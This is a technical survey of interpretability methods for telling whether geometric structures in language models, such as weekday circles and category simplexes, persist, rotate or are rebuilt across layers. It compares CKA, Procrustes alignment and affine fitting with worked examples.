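# Does a geometric structure survive from layer to layer? Crosscoders, tuned lenses, CKA and Procrustes alignment compared

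## What it means for a structure to persist, rotate or be rebuilt

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. They split the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turn each token into a long list of numbers, and pass the lists through a stack of layers that each revise them. Some concepts form recognisable shapes in these numbers. The days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and the members of a category can sit at the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

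The same shape often appears in several layers of one model. The later copy may be the earlier one passed on unchanged, the earlier one moved to new directions, or a shape the model computed again from something else. Researchers have several tools for distinguishing these cases, and the tools define "the same shape" differently.

### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update of layer ℓ as

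h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. An activation is the value of h on one input at one layer. Unrolled, the formula makes any activation a sum: the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there by default, without further computation, until another layer deletes it. They also note that the stream has no special axes, so rotating all of it would not change the model's behaviour, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated too. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, specifies that the same rotation has to apply to the token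 embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix. This freedom therefore does not let a single layer change coordinates on its own, and it makes sense to ask whether a direction at layer 5 is the same direction at layer 20.

Much research treats a concept as one direction in this space. The dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The weekday circle is one exception, because it needs at least two directions. Models also seem to hold far more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so their directions overlap a little.

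Researchers usually separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary D of directions and approximates each activation h as Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries. Training minimises the approximation error while limiting the number or size of the active entries. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed decoder direction and an activation strength that depends on the input. An ordinary SAE covers a single layer. Barez and colleagues report that retraining one from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, so SAEs trained on two layers can differ for reasons unrelated to the layers.

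### Two running examples

To obtain the weekday circle, a researcher runs a model on sentences that differ only in the day and averages the activations for each day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used 20 templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which gave 140 prompts and seven averages, or centroids. The shortest closed tour through the centroids visited the days in calendar order.

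The weekday "circle" is closer to seven separate points than to a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), noted that weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and Gupta and colleagues later found little of meaning between the corners. For instance, stating a clock time moved an activation at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Comparing seven labelled points instead of a continuous curve therefore loses little.

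The surrounding text moves the points, but mostly all together. In natural text, the activations for one weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, which fell to 0.23 once the researchers subtracted the shift that all seven days shared. That shift doesn't change the ring's shape, so comparisons between layers usually begin by subtracting the mean of the centroids.

The category simplex could be a tetrahedron with mammals, birds, fish and reptiles at its four corners, each equally far from the other three. The categories have no order to recover, and the tetrahedron spans three dimensions, one more than the circle.

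### Three verdicts

Let X be the table of centroids at an early layer, one row per label, with the mean subtracted. Let Y be the same table at a later layer.

- Persist: Y = X. The circle occupies the same plane and each day has the same position in it.
- Rotate: Y = XR, where R is an orthogonal matrix (RᵀR = I), meaning a rotation or reflection that preserves every distance and angle. The circle usually ends up in a new plane, though a turn within the old plane, with Monday landing where Tuesday was, counts as well.
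- Rebuild: the model computes Y from information other than X.

"Persist" and "rotate" describe a structure's position, whereas "rebuild" describes its history. If the distances between the rows of Y match those between the rows of X, then XXᵀ = YYᵀ, and Y = XR for some orthogonal R, however Y was produced. A perfect rotational fit therefore cannot rule out rebuilding. Even Y = X cannot, since one layer could erase the circle and a later one could recompute it in the same place. So "persist" and "rotate" also need a causal condition, that a change to X carries through to Y.

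Rebuilding seems to happen in real models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" They could recover a circle for the named day at that day's token throughout the layers. At the last token, where the model answers, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22–25. In between, at layer 18, the model used no weekday circle and instead added two numbers in a code with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When the researchers transplanted a sum from a plain addition prompt into a weekday prompt at that layer, the model tended to name the matching day. The two circles look alike and an ordinary sum connects them, but the second represents a different day at a different token, so this is rebuilding in a looser sense than the definition above.

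Real cases can also be mixed. For example, a layer may stretch the circle into an ellipse, so that Y = XA with A not orthogonal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) fitted the best linear map and the best pure rotation to each layer, and used the gap between them to measure reshaping. Rotation accounted for most of what the linear map explained, but the first layer reshaped the stream three to five times as much as any later one. A comparison that includes the first layer is therefore likely to show some stretching.

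A structure may also fade (Y = cX with c below 1). Even an unchanged structure can fade relative to the stream, because the stream's norm tends to grow with depth and each layer rescales the stream before using it. Rebuilding may also be partial, as in Y = aXR + Z, where Z comes from elsewhere, such as a later clause that also reveals which day it is.

### Moving a circle by addition

In a network whose layers replace their input, rotating a circle is no harder than leaving it alone. A transformer layer can only add. Take a weekday circle of radius 1 in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, so that a day at angle θ sits at

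x = cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂

and suppose that a later layer holds the same circle in a perpendicular plane, at

y = cos θ · e₃ + sin θ · e₄.

The layers in between must have added u = y − x, where +y writes a new copy and −x erases the old one. Since x and y are perpendicular and each has length 1, u has length √2 at all seven points, which makes the update longer than x itself.

If the layers write the new copy without erasing the old one, the result is x + y, a circle of radius √2 in a plane tilted 45° from the original. The old copy is still intact, so a detector fitted to the early plane would still work at full strength, even though the angle alone makes the circle look as if it has rotated halfway to the new plane.

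Small turns need much shorter updates. A turn by an angle φ needs an update of length 2 sin(φ/2), which is about 0.52 for 30°. Three such turns in the same direction bring the circle to the perpendicular plane.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that layers erase information, such as MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They suggested that some components clear space in the stream, a role they called "memory management". Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) observed a case directly in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. In a four-layer model, one attention head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed about 91% of it by writing in the opposite direction. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six, 0.91 of the vector survived that layer's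 attention step, against 0.12 in a normal run, so the erasing heads were responding to what the first head had written. This is one head in one small model, and it shows the erasing half of a rotation but not a new copy written elsewhere.

For the writing half, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares the directions of features present both in the stream before an MLP and in that MLP's output. The directions agreed only weakly, but more than expected by chance. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this to mean that MLPs pass many features on unmodified but along a different axis.

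Whole sets of concepts may rotate together. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models and found that their concept directions rotated almost rigidly, by about 29° per layer. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary token activations and not to the concepts, predicted the next layer's arrangement with R² = 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no movement. These figures are consistent, because a 29° turn requires an update about half as long as the radius, and the square of one half, 0.25, is close to the 0.24 left unexplained by assuming no movement.

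Oskin's analysis traces the rotation to the asymmetric part of each layer's average linear response. That part is about as large as in a random matrix, which suggests that the rotation is not a mechanism for moving concepts out of the way. The same small network can rotate some of its contents and write others anew. The models' final answers did not arise by rotation, which explained only 38% of the change over the last layers, and most of the resulting state was new content.

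### Four ways to be the same

Four criteria are in use for calling two structures the same, and each tool commits its user to one of them.

| Criterion | The two structures are the same if... | Tools that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Same directions | they point the same way in the stream | cosine similarity between layers; one SAE shared by all layers |
| Same shape | the distances between labelled points agree, wherever the points lie | CKA, a 0-to-1 score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs; Procrustes alignment, the best-fitting rotation or reflection; more loosely, translators such as the tuned lens, learned maps that may also stretch |
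| Same inputs | the same texts activate them | crosscoders, sparse dictionaries with one set of latents for several layers; matching of separate SAEs by when their latents fire |
| Same causal origin | the later one depends on the earlier one | ablation (deleting a component mid-run) and other interventions; the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of small changes |

In practice, a structure can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Lindsey and colleagues show a feature that lasts through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. It counts as one feature by the criterion of same inputs but as many by that of same directions. The two circles in Llama's weekday arithmetic share a shape but not a direct origin.

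A matching shape in two layers is also stronger evidence of persistence for some structures than for others. Of the 5,040 ways to assign the seven days to the corners of a regular heptagon, only 14 reproduce the distances between days in the weekly cycle. With a regular tetrahedron, all 24 assignments give the same distances, so any four equally spaced categories match any other four. A match between regular simplexes, such as tetrahedra, is therefore weak evidence that anything has been carried forward from one layer to the next.

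### What depends on the verdict

A linear probe is a direction w that detects a concept through the dot product w·h with the activation h. A steering vector is a displacement δ added to h to change the model's behavior. Both are fitted at one layer, but people often want to use them at another, which works if the structure persists. If the structure has rotated by an angle φ, the old probe keeps only a fraction cos φ of its signal, and if the structure has moved into a perpendicular plane, the probe keeps none.

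Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a survey of 29 models, suggests that the loss is often large. Henry followed 17 concepts through the layers in which each takes form. The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last of those layers averaged 0.285, equivalent to about 73°, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at 0.97. Henry is an independent researcher, and the paper's second version withdraws several claims made in the first. Because Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, the figure also doesn't show whether a direction rotated or the model computed a new one. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that some directions keep their meaning across layers, helped by the residual connections. Anyone moving a probe to another layer therefore has to check whether it still works there.

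A map between the layers lets us translate the probe or steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives the rules for maps between two models, and the same algebra applies to two layers. Suppose the later activation is roughly Mh + b, where h is the earlier activation. Adding δ to h then adds Mδ to the later activation, so a steering vector δ becomes Mδ. A probe w has to give the same score as before, which requires the reverse map. If h is roughly M′ times the later activation plus a constant, the new probe is M′ᵀw. The two rules coincide for a pure rotation but differ for a stretch. If the map doubles one axis, a steering vector along that axis doubles and a probe weight halves.

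When a later layer rebuilds a circle, a translated probe still reads it, because the shape is there, but steering the early circle doesn't affect it. Pushing the early circle from Monday to Tuesday leaves the late one at Monday, because the late circle never depended on the early one.

Whether a structure persists, rotates or is rebuilt also changes how many steps a circuit has. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that produces some behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs at each layer produce 13 features, most of them linked by arrows that show only that a feature is still present, while an ideal crosscoder produces three. The shorter diagram is right if the repeated features persist or rotate, but it omits a real computation if the model rebuilt one of them. Lindsey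 and colleagues warn that the simplified causal account probably differs from what the model does.

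## Where circles and simplexes have been found in models

Most reports of circles and simplexes concern one layer at a time. When researchers looked at several layers, they usually fitted each one separately. Their results therefore show which layers contain a shape, but not whether it is the same structure from layer to layer.

### Circles for days, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by searching an SAE's latents without using weekday labels. Training tends to place many latents around a circle, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every day, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from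 one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

A group of latents can span a plane without representing anything that needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude.
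- Mixture: a and b are never active together, as in a code with one direction per dog breed.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the test measures how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and a high value means no rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest share of a feature's active inputs that fit inside a thin flat band. A genuinely two-dimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

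A category simplex fails this test. If the categories are equally common, a plane through three corners of a tetrahedron contains 75% of the inputs, whereas a line through a heptagon meets at most two corners, or 29%. Engels and colleagues give a simplex with one active corner at a time as an example of a mixture. Their search would tend to miss category simplexes even in a layer that had many of them.

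In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half by eye. They found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which the two indices together ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model, they found circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. About 2,000 inspected groups there yielded no other clear case. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday sums correctly despite having the circle, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. (Patching experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use theirs.)

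Engels and colleagues plotted activations at the day's token in every layer of those two larger models, on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The top two components showed a circle in many layers but not in all, and much of the remaining variation came from the number of days to add. Gupta and colleagues compared centroids from neutral sentences and found the days in calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. This is very unlikely to be luck, because seven points have 360 possible cyclic orders. The layers without a visible circle in the earlier plots may therefore still contain one that the chosen axes didn't show, although the prompts and the Llama versions differed between the two studies.

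A plot can also fail to show a circle that is there. At the last token in layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the top components showed no circle for the answer to the sum. The circle appeared only after Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that the named day and the number of days could each predict.

Gupta and colleagues found that in natural text, the ring shrank at later tokens to roughly a tenth of its radius at the day's own token. If a comparison between layers also changes the token position, this shrinkage could look like an effect of depth.

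### Circular probes and number circles

Researchers can also search for a circle directly, with a circular probe. This is a linear map P from activations to a plane, fitted so that each labelled activation x lands near its assigned place on a circle. For day number k, the fit minimises the sum of

‖P x − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖²

over all the activations. For numbers, n replaces k and a chosen period T replaces 7. With T = 10, all numbers that share a last digit have the same target.

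With only seven labels, such a probe can succeed too easily. If the seven centroids span six dimensions, they form a simplex, and for any ordering of the days, some linear map with an offset sends its corners exactly onto a heptagon in that order. A good fit would then be no evidence that the model arranges the days in calendar order. Engels and colleagues cut the activations down to five principal components before fitting, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Numbers allow a better test, because a researcher can fit the probe on some numbers and try it on others.

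Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, ran such a test on token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They took the numbers 0 to 999 and trained linear classifiers to predict n mod T from the embedding e(n). This is a looser requirement than a circular probe's, since ten separable groups need not lie on a circle. They also computed the Fourier transform of the embeddings,

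F(1/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi n/T), with N = 1000,

which is large when the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every T numbers.

Every system examined had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including older word embeddings. So did the frequencies of numbers in the training text, with no model involved. Classifier scores varied far more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on 10 billion tokens scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance on the same data, although its spike at period 10 was larger.

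The two measures can disagree because the spikes depend only on averages. The total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics measures how far apart the class averages are (for instance, the average embeddings of numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on), but not how widely the members of each class scatter. Fu and colleagues prove this with an embedding on a line. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder, and let e(n) = A·r + B·m. A determines the power of the spike. When B is small, numbers with the same remainder sit together, but when B is large, the classes interleave and no linear classifier does much better than guessing. Centroids also leave out this scatter. Seven weekday centroids can form a perfect ring in two layers even if the activations for different days overlap badly in one of them.

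Training details also affect what models learn. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the transformer's classifiers fell to chance. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised it above chance. In models trained only on addition, circular representations appeared when numbers spanned several tokens, because each output token then requires a sum modulo 1000. With one token per number, the result varied with the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Embeddings therefore need to be tested for a circle even when the model's spectrum has all the usual spikes.

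### Category simplexes in the output space

The main evidence for category simplexes comes from the very end of the model. A transformer turns its final activation ℓ into next-token probabilities by comparing it with an unembedding vector g(y) for each token y, so that P(y) is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)). Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a category's vector by its effect on these probabilities. Adding the "bird" vector to ℓ should make all bird words more likely by the same factor, without changing the odds among the other words. With a suitable origin, this requires

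ℓ_bird · g(y) = b for every bird word y, and 0 for every other word,

where b is a positive constant.

The simplex follows from this definition. If the categories are mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, a bird word has a non-zero dot product with the bird vector and a zero dot product with the other three, so no combination of those three can equal the bird vector. The same holds for each category, so the four vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, though not necessarily a regular one. Park and colleagues also prove that the animal vector is perpendicular to the differences between its subcategories' vectors, so moving from "mammal" to "bird" leaves the amount of "animal" unchanged.

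They tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma they used 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They fitted each noun category's vector to 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members landed near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members also landed near 0.

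Critics replied that the simplexes themselves mean little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with categories made of unrelated objects and then with an untrained unembedding matrix, and found simplexes both times. The method first "whitens" the unembedding vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening would make all its token vectors perpendicular, and any invented categories would form a simplex. Gemma-2B has far more tokens (256,000) than dimensions (2,048), but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The method also made even joy and sadness perpendicular instead of opposed.

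In a reply, Park defended the result on perpendicular directions. When the researchers estimated each category from its own random subset of words, the effect disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. That answers part of the criticism, but not the objection about simplexes, because almost any four averages in a large space form a tetrahedron. The held-out words are better evidence, because a new member of a random category would have no reason to land at the right corner.

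Finding these simplexes in the final layer doesn't show that middle layers contain them. The definition relies on the direct link between ℓ and the token probabilities, and Park and colleagues say that their whitening works only for the final layer. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, cite the nearest results for hidden layers. In some of that work, linear maps of hidden activations predicted a general concept from a specific one, and other work recovered distances in the WordNet hierarchy. These results are weaker, because both could hold in a layer that doesn't place four categories at the corners of a tetrahedron. A convincing test in a middle layer would be to fit the corners using some animals and check where the others fall.

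### Belief simplexes, and a shape spread over layers

A simplex can also represent uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a running probability for each state. Let η be the row of these probabilities, and let T(x) be the matrix of chances of moving from one state to another while emitting token x. After seeing x, the observer's belief becomes

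η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal odds.

For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the last layer and in individual earlier layers. The regression also worked on the 80% of the data held out from fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

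The result was different for a second process, Random–Random–XOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, which lie in a four-dimensional simplex. The concatenated activations of all the trained transformer's layers contained the arrangement of these beliefs, but no single layer did. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with R² = 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

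Shai and colleagues attribute this to the training task. Many of the 36 beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next token, so the final layer can merge them without worsening the prediction. The differences between them matter only for later tokens, so they only need to be represented somewhere in the model's layers.

This adds a fourth possibility to persisting, rotating and being rebuilt: a structure may be spread over layers. Suppose an early layer stores only cos θ for each weekday along some direction, with Monday at θ = 0. Tuesday and Sunday then coincide, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. If a later layer adds sin θ along the same direction, the stream there holds cos θ + sin θ, which is still a single number. Neither layer contains a circle, but both coordinates can be recovered, because the early layer gives cos θ and subtracting it from the later one gives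 sin θ. Any method that first looks for the shape in each layer would miss it. However, joining layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes overfitting easier.

These are tiny models with three to five hidden states. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full simplex to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold only a compressed version. Gupta and colleagues cite *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) among studies in which interventions that follow such geometry changed a language model's behaviour. Their own weekday prompts did not produce the belief pattern. In a belief simplex, even odds on Monday and Thursday would sit halfway between the two corners. The activations instead stayed in line with one day or the other and moved towards the ring's centre.

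### What two matching plots leave undecided

Suppose plots of layers 5 and 20 both show the seven weekdays in a ring. Each plot's axes are chosen to fit that layer's data, so the plots look the same whether the ring stayed in place or moved to a perpendicular plane. They also can't show whether the ring rotated within its plane, because the signs of principal components are arbitrary, and so is their orientation when two components explain equal variance. If the plots are scaled to fit the page, they also hide whether the ring shrank to a small part of the residual stream. Neither plot shows whether layer 20 used what layer 5 represented.

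Similar shapes can also represent different quantities. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes two fractals in transformers trained on Mess3, one after the attention step and one in the final layer's output. Only the later one matches the correct beliefs. Attention builds the earlier one by summing contributions from past tokens, with less weight on more distant tokens. This need not contradict the finding that individual layers contain the belief fractal, since a regression can recover the correct beliefs from activations whose most visible shape is different.

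### Shapes that come from the training text

Circles and hierarchies also appear in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector and has no layers. Its vectors come approximately from a matrix M, where M_ij measures how much more often words i and j occur near each other than they would by chance. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

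A small invented example shows how a circle results. Let M depend only on the distance between two days in the week: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines around the week. Leaving out the constant one, which disappears when the mean is subtracted, they come in three pairs with eigenvalues

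λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)],

or 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The leading pair places the days on a circle in calendar order and accounts for 66% of the variance. If all pairs of different days instead had the value 0.4, the six eigenvalues would all equal 0.6, and the days would form a regular simplex in six dimensions. The same procedure gives a circle or a simplex, depending on whether days close together in the week occur together more often.

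Real text seems to have enough of this symmetry. According to Fu and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues (2026) found in word2vec the same curved arrangements of months and years that language models learn, and traced them to such a symmetry in the co-occurrence statistics. Nava and Wyart traced the geometry of hierarchies to co-occurrence statistics too. They found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in the WordNet tree, and proved that this makes the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before narrow ones (animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees). Word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings both followed this pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that such geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

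These results concern word vectors at a model's input and output, so extending them to the layers in between is an inference. Still, they considerably weaken the case that geometric structure persists from layer to layer. A model that learns its input embeddings and unembeddings separately could learn a weekday circle in each from the text alone, without carrying the structure from one to the other. The two circles would match in shape and order because both reflect the same weekly cycle.

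## What each comparison can detect in principle

Two circles can match because both reflect the same text, so it matters what counts as a match under each measure. Most of the comparisons use linear CKA, orthogonal Procrustes alignment or least-squares affine fitting, all of which start from the mean-subtracted centroid tables X (early layer) and Y (late layer).

One example can run through all of them. Let the early layer hold seven equally spaced points on a unit circle. Day k, counting Monday as 0, sits at the angle θₖ = 2πk/7, and its row in X is

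(cos θₖ, sin θₖ, 0, 0, ...).

Over the seven days, the squared cosines add up to 3.5, the squared sines also add up to 3.5, and the products of cosine and sine add up to 0. In the ring's plane, XᵀX is therefore 3.5 times the identity matrix, and it is zero elsewhere. The late layer holds one of these:

- Moved ring: (0, 0, cos θₖ, sin θₖ), the same circle in a perpendicular plane.
- Stretched ring: (2 cos θₖ, sin θₖ, 0, 0), an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.
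- Reordered ring: (cos 2θₖ, sin 2θₖ, 0, 0), the same seven positions visited in steps of two. Going round it, the days run Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

The simplest comparison treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists, tr(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 0 for the moved ring, where every day is perpendicular to its old position. It is also 0 for the reordered ring, where Monday stays put and the other days turn by angles whose cosines cancel Monday's. So a cosine of 0 doesn't distinguish a ring that has rotated intact from one whose days have changed places.

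### Linear CKA

The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every day with every other day. Rotating the whole table leaves these products alone, so comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ compares the two arrangements regardless of where they lie. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, again read as long lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it as

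CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The "kernel" in the name is the function that measures how similar two inputs are, and "linear" means this function is the dot product.

For the moved ring, XᵀY has two non-zero entries of 3.5, so the numerator of CKA is 2 × 3.5² = 24.5. XᵀX and YᵀY each have norm √24.5, so the denominator is also 24.5 and CKA is exactly 1.

For the stretched ring, XᵀY has 7 and 3.5 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 49 + 12.25 = 61.25. YᵀY has 14 and 3.5 on its diagonal, so its norm is √208.25 = 14.43. The norm of XᵀX is 4.95. CKA is therefore 61.25 / (4.95 × 14.43) = 0.857.

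For the reordered ring, every entry of XᵀY is zero. For instance, the sum of cos θₖ cos 2θₖ equals half the sum of cos 3θₖ + cos θₖ, and both terms sum to zero over the week. So CKA is 0, although the points in each layer form a perfect circle. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that measures of this family do not directly capture topological properties, such as whether points form a loop.

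The late ring could still have been computed from the original one despite the 0. Since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, a layer could produce the reordered ring by multiplying the original ring's coordinates together, and an MLP can approximate such products. Linear measures miss this dependence because it is quadratic.

CKA stays the same if either table is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances because, they argue, rotating the activations doesn't affect how gradient descent trains a network. Arbitrary stretching does affect training, so they argue that a measure shouldn't ignore it. Because of these invariances, CKA gives a ring a score of 1 whether it has stayed in place, moved or shrunk uniformly.

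*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that raw linear CKA is sensitive to duplicated features, so copying a feature can lower the score even when nothing is lost. Suppose a layer holds the weekday ring and some unrelated content, each in two dimensions, with equal variance in all four. If a later layer adds a second copy of the ring without erasing the first, the ring counts double in YYᵀ and CKA falls to (2·2 + 2·1) / (√4 × √10) = 0.949.

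### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings X closest to Y:

minimise ‖Y − XR‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY). R affects only the last term, so the best R maximises that trace. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σᵢ, the singular values. The trace then becomes

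tr(ΣZ) = Σᵢ σᵢ zᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The maximum comes when Z = I, which gives R = UVᵀ. (Rotating Y onto X instead requires the transpose, VUᵀ. The lemma in Williams and colleagues prints UVᵀ for that case, but its own proof arrives at VUᵀ.)

At the optimum, the trace equals the sum of the singular values, written ‖XᵀY‖∗. Dividing by the sizes of the tables gives a normalised similarity,

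‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

which is the highest cosine that any rotation or reflection of X can achieve. For the moved ring, the singular values are 3.5 and 3.5, and 7 / (√7 × √7) = 1. For the stretched ring they are 7 and 3.5, and 10.5 / (√7 × √17.5) = 0.949. For the reordered ring they are all 0.

The square of this number is the share of Y's variation that a rotated and rescaled copy of X explains, which is 90% for the ellipse. The best-fitting copy is a circle of radius 1.5, which misses every day by 0.5. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used such leftover distances to find images that different vision models represent alike. For weekdays, these distances could show that six days moved together and Sunday did not.

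Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, note that the unnormalised Procrustes distance is zero exactly when all pairwise distances between points agree. It can therefore detect when a structure shrinks uniformly between layers, which the normalised version and CKA cannot, but it still gives the same score to a ring that stays unchanged and one that is rotated.

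Procrustes alignment returns R itself, so a researcher can check whether R moves the ring's plane. The ring determines what R does in only two of the thousands of dimensions, and the decomposition fills in the rest arbitrarily, so a total rotation angle for R would be mostly an artefact. The method also counts a reversed week (Monday, Sunday, Saturday and so on) as a perfect match. Forbidding reflections wouldn't change that, because an ordinary rotation through a third dimension can turn a flat ring over.

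### Affine fitting

An affine fit allows any matrix W plus an offset. Since both tables have had their means subtracted, the best offset is zero and the problem is to

minimise ‖Y − XW‖² over all W.

When XᵀX is invertible, the solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Otherwise, a generalised inverse replaces (XᵀX)⁻¹. The usual summary is R², the share of Y's variation that the fit explains. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the column space of X, then R² = ‖QᵀY‖² / ‖Y‖².

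The stretched ring now fits exactly, with a W that doubles one axis and leaves the other unchanged. The moved ring fits exactly too. The reordered ring has R² = 0, because its columns are perpendicular to those of X.

Unlike CKA and Procrustes similarity, R² depends on the direction of prediction, so it can distinguish lost information from added information. If the late layer flattens the ring onto a line, keeping only cos θₖ, the early layer predicts the late one perfectly, but the late one predicts only half of the early layer's variation. If the late layer instead keeps the ring and adds the reordered ring in a new plane, the two R² values swap. CKA and Procrustes similarity are 0.707 in both cases.

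| The late layer holds | Cosine | CKA | Procrustes similarity | R², early to late | R², late to early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the moved ring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the stretched ring | 0.949 | 0.857 | 0.949 | 1 | 1 |
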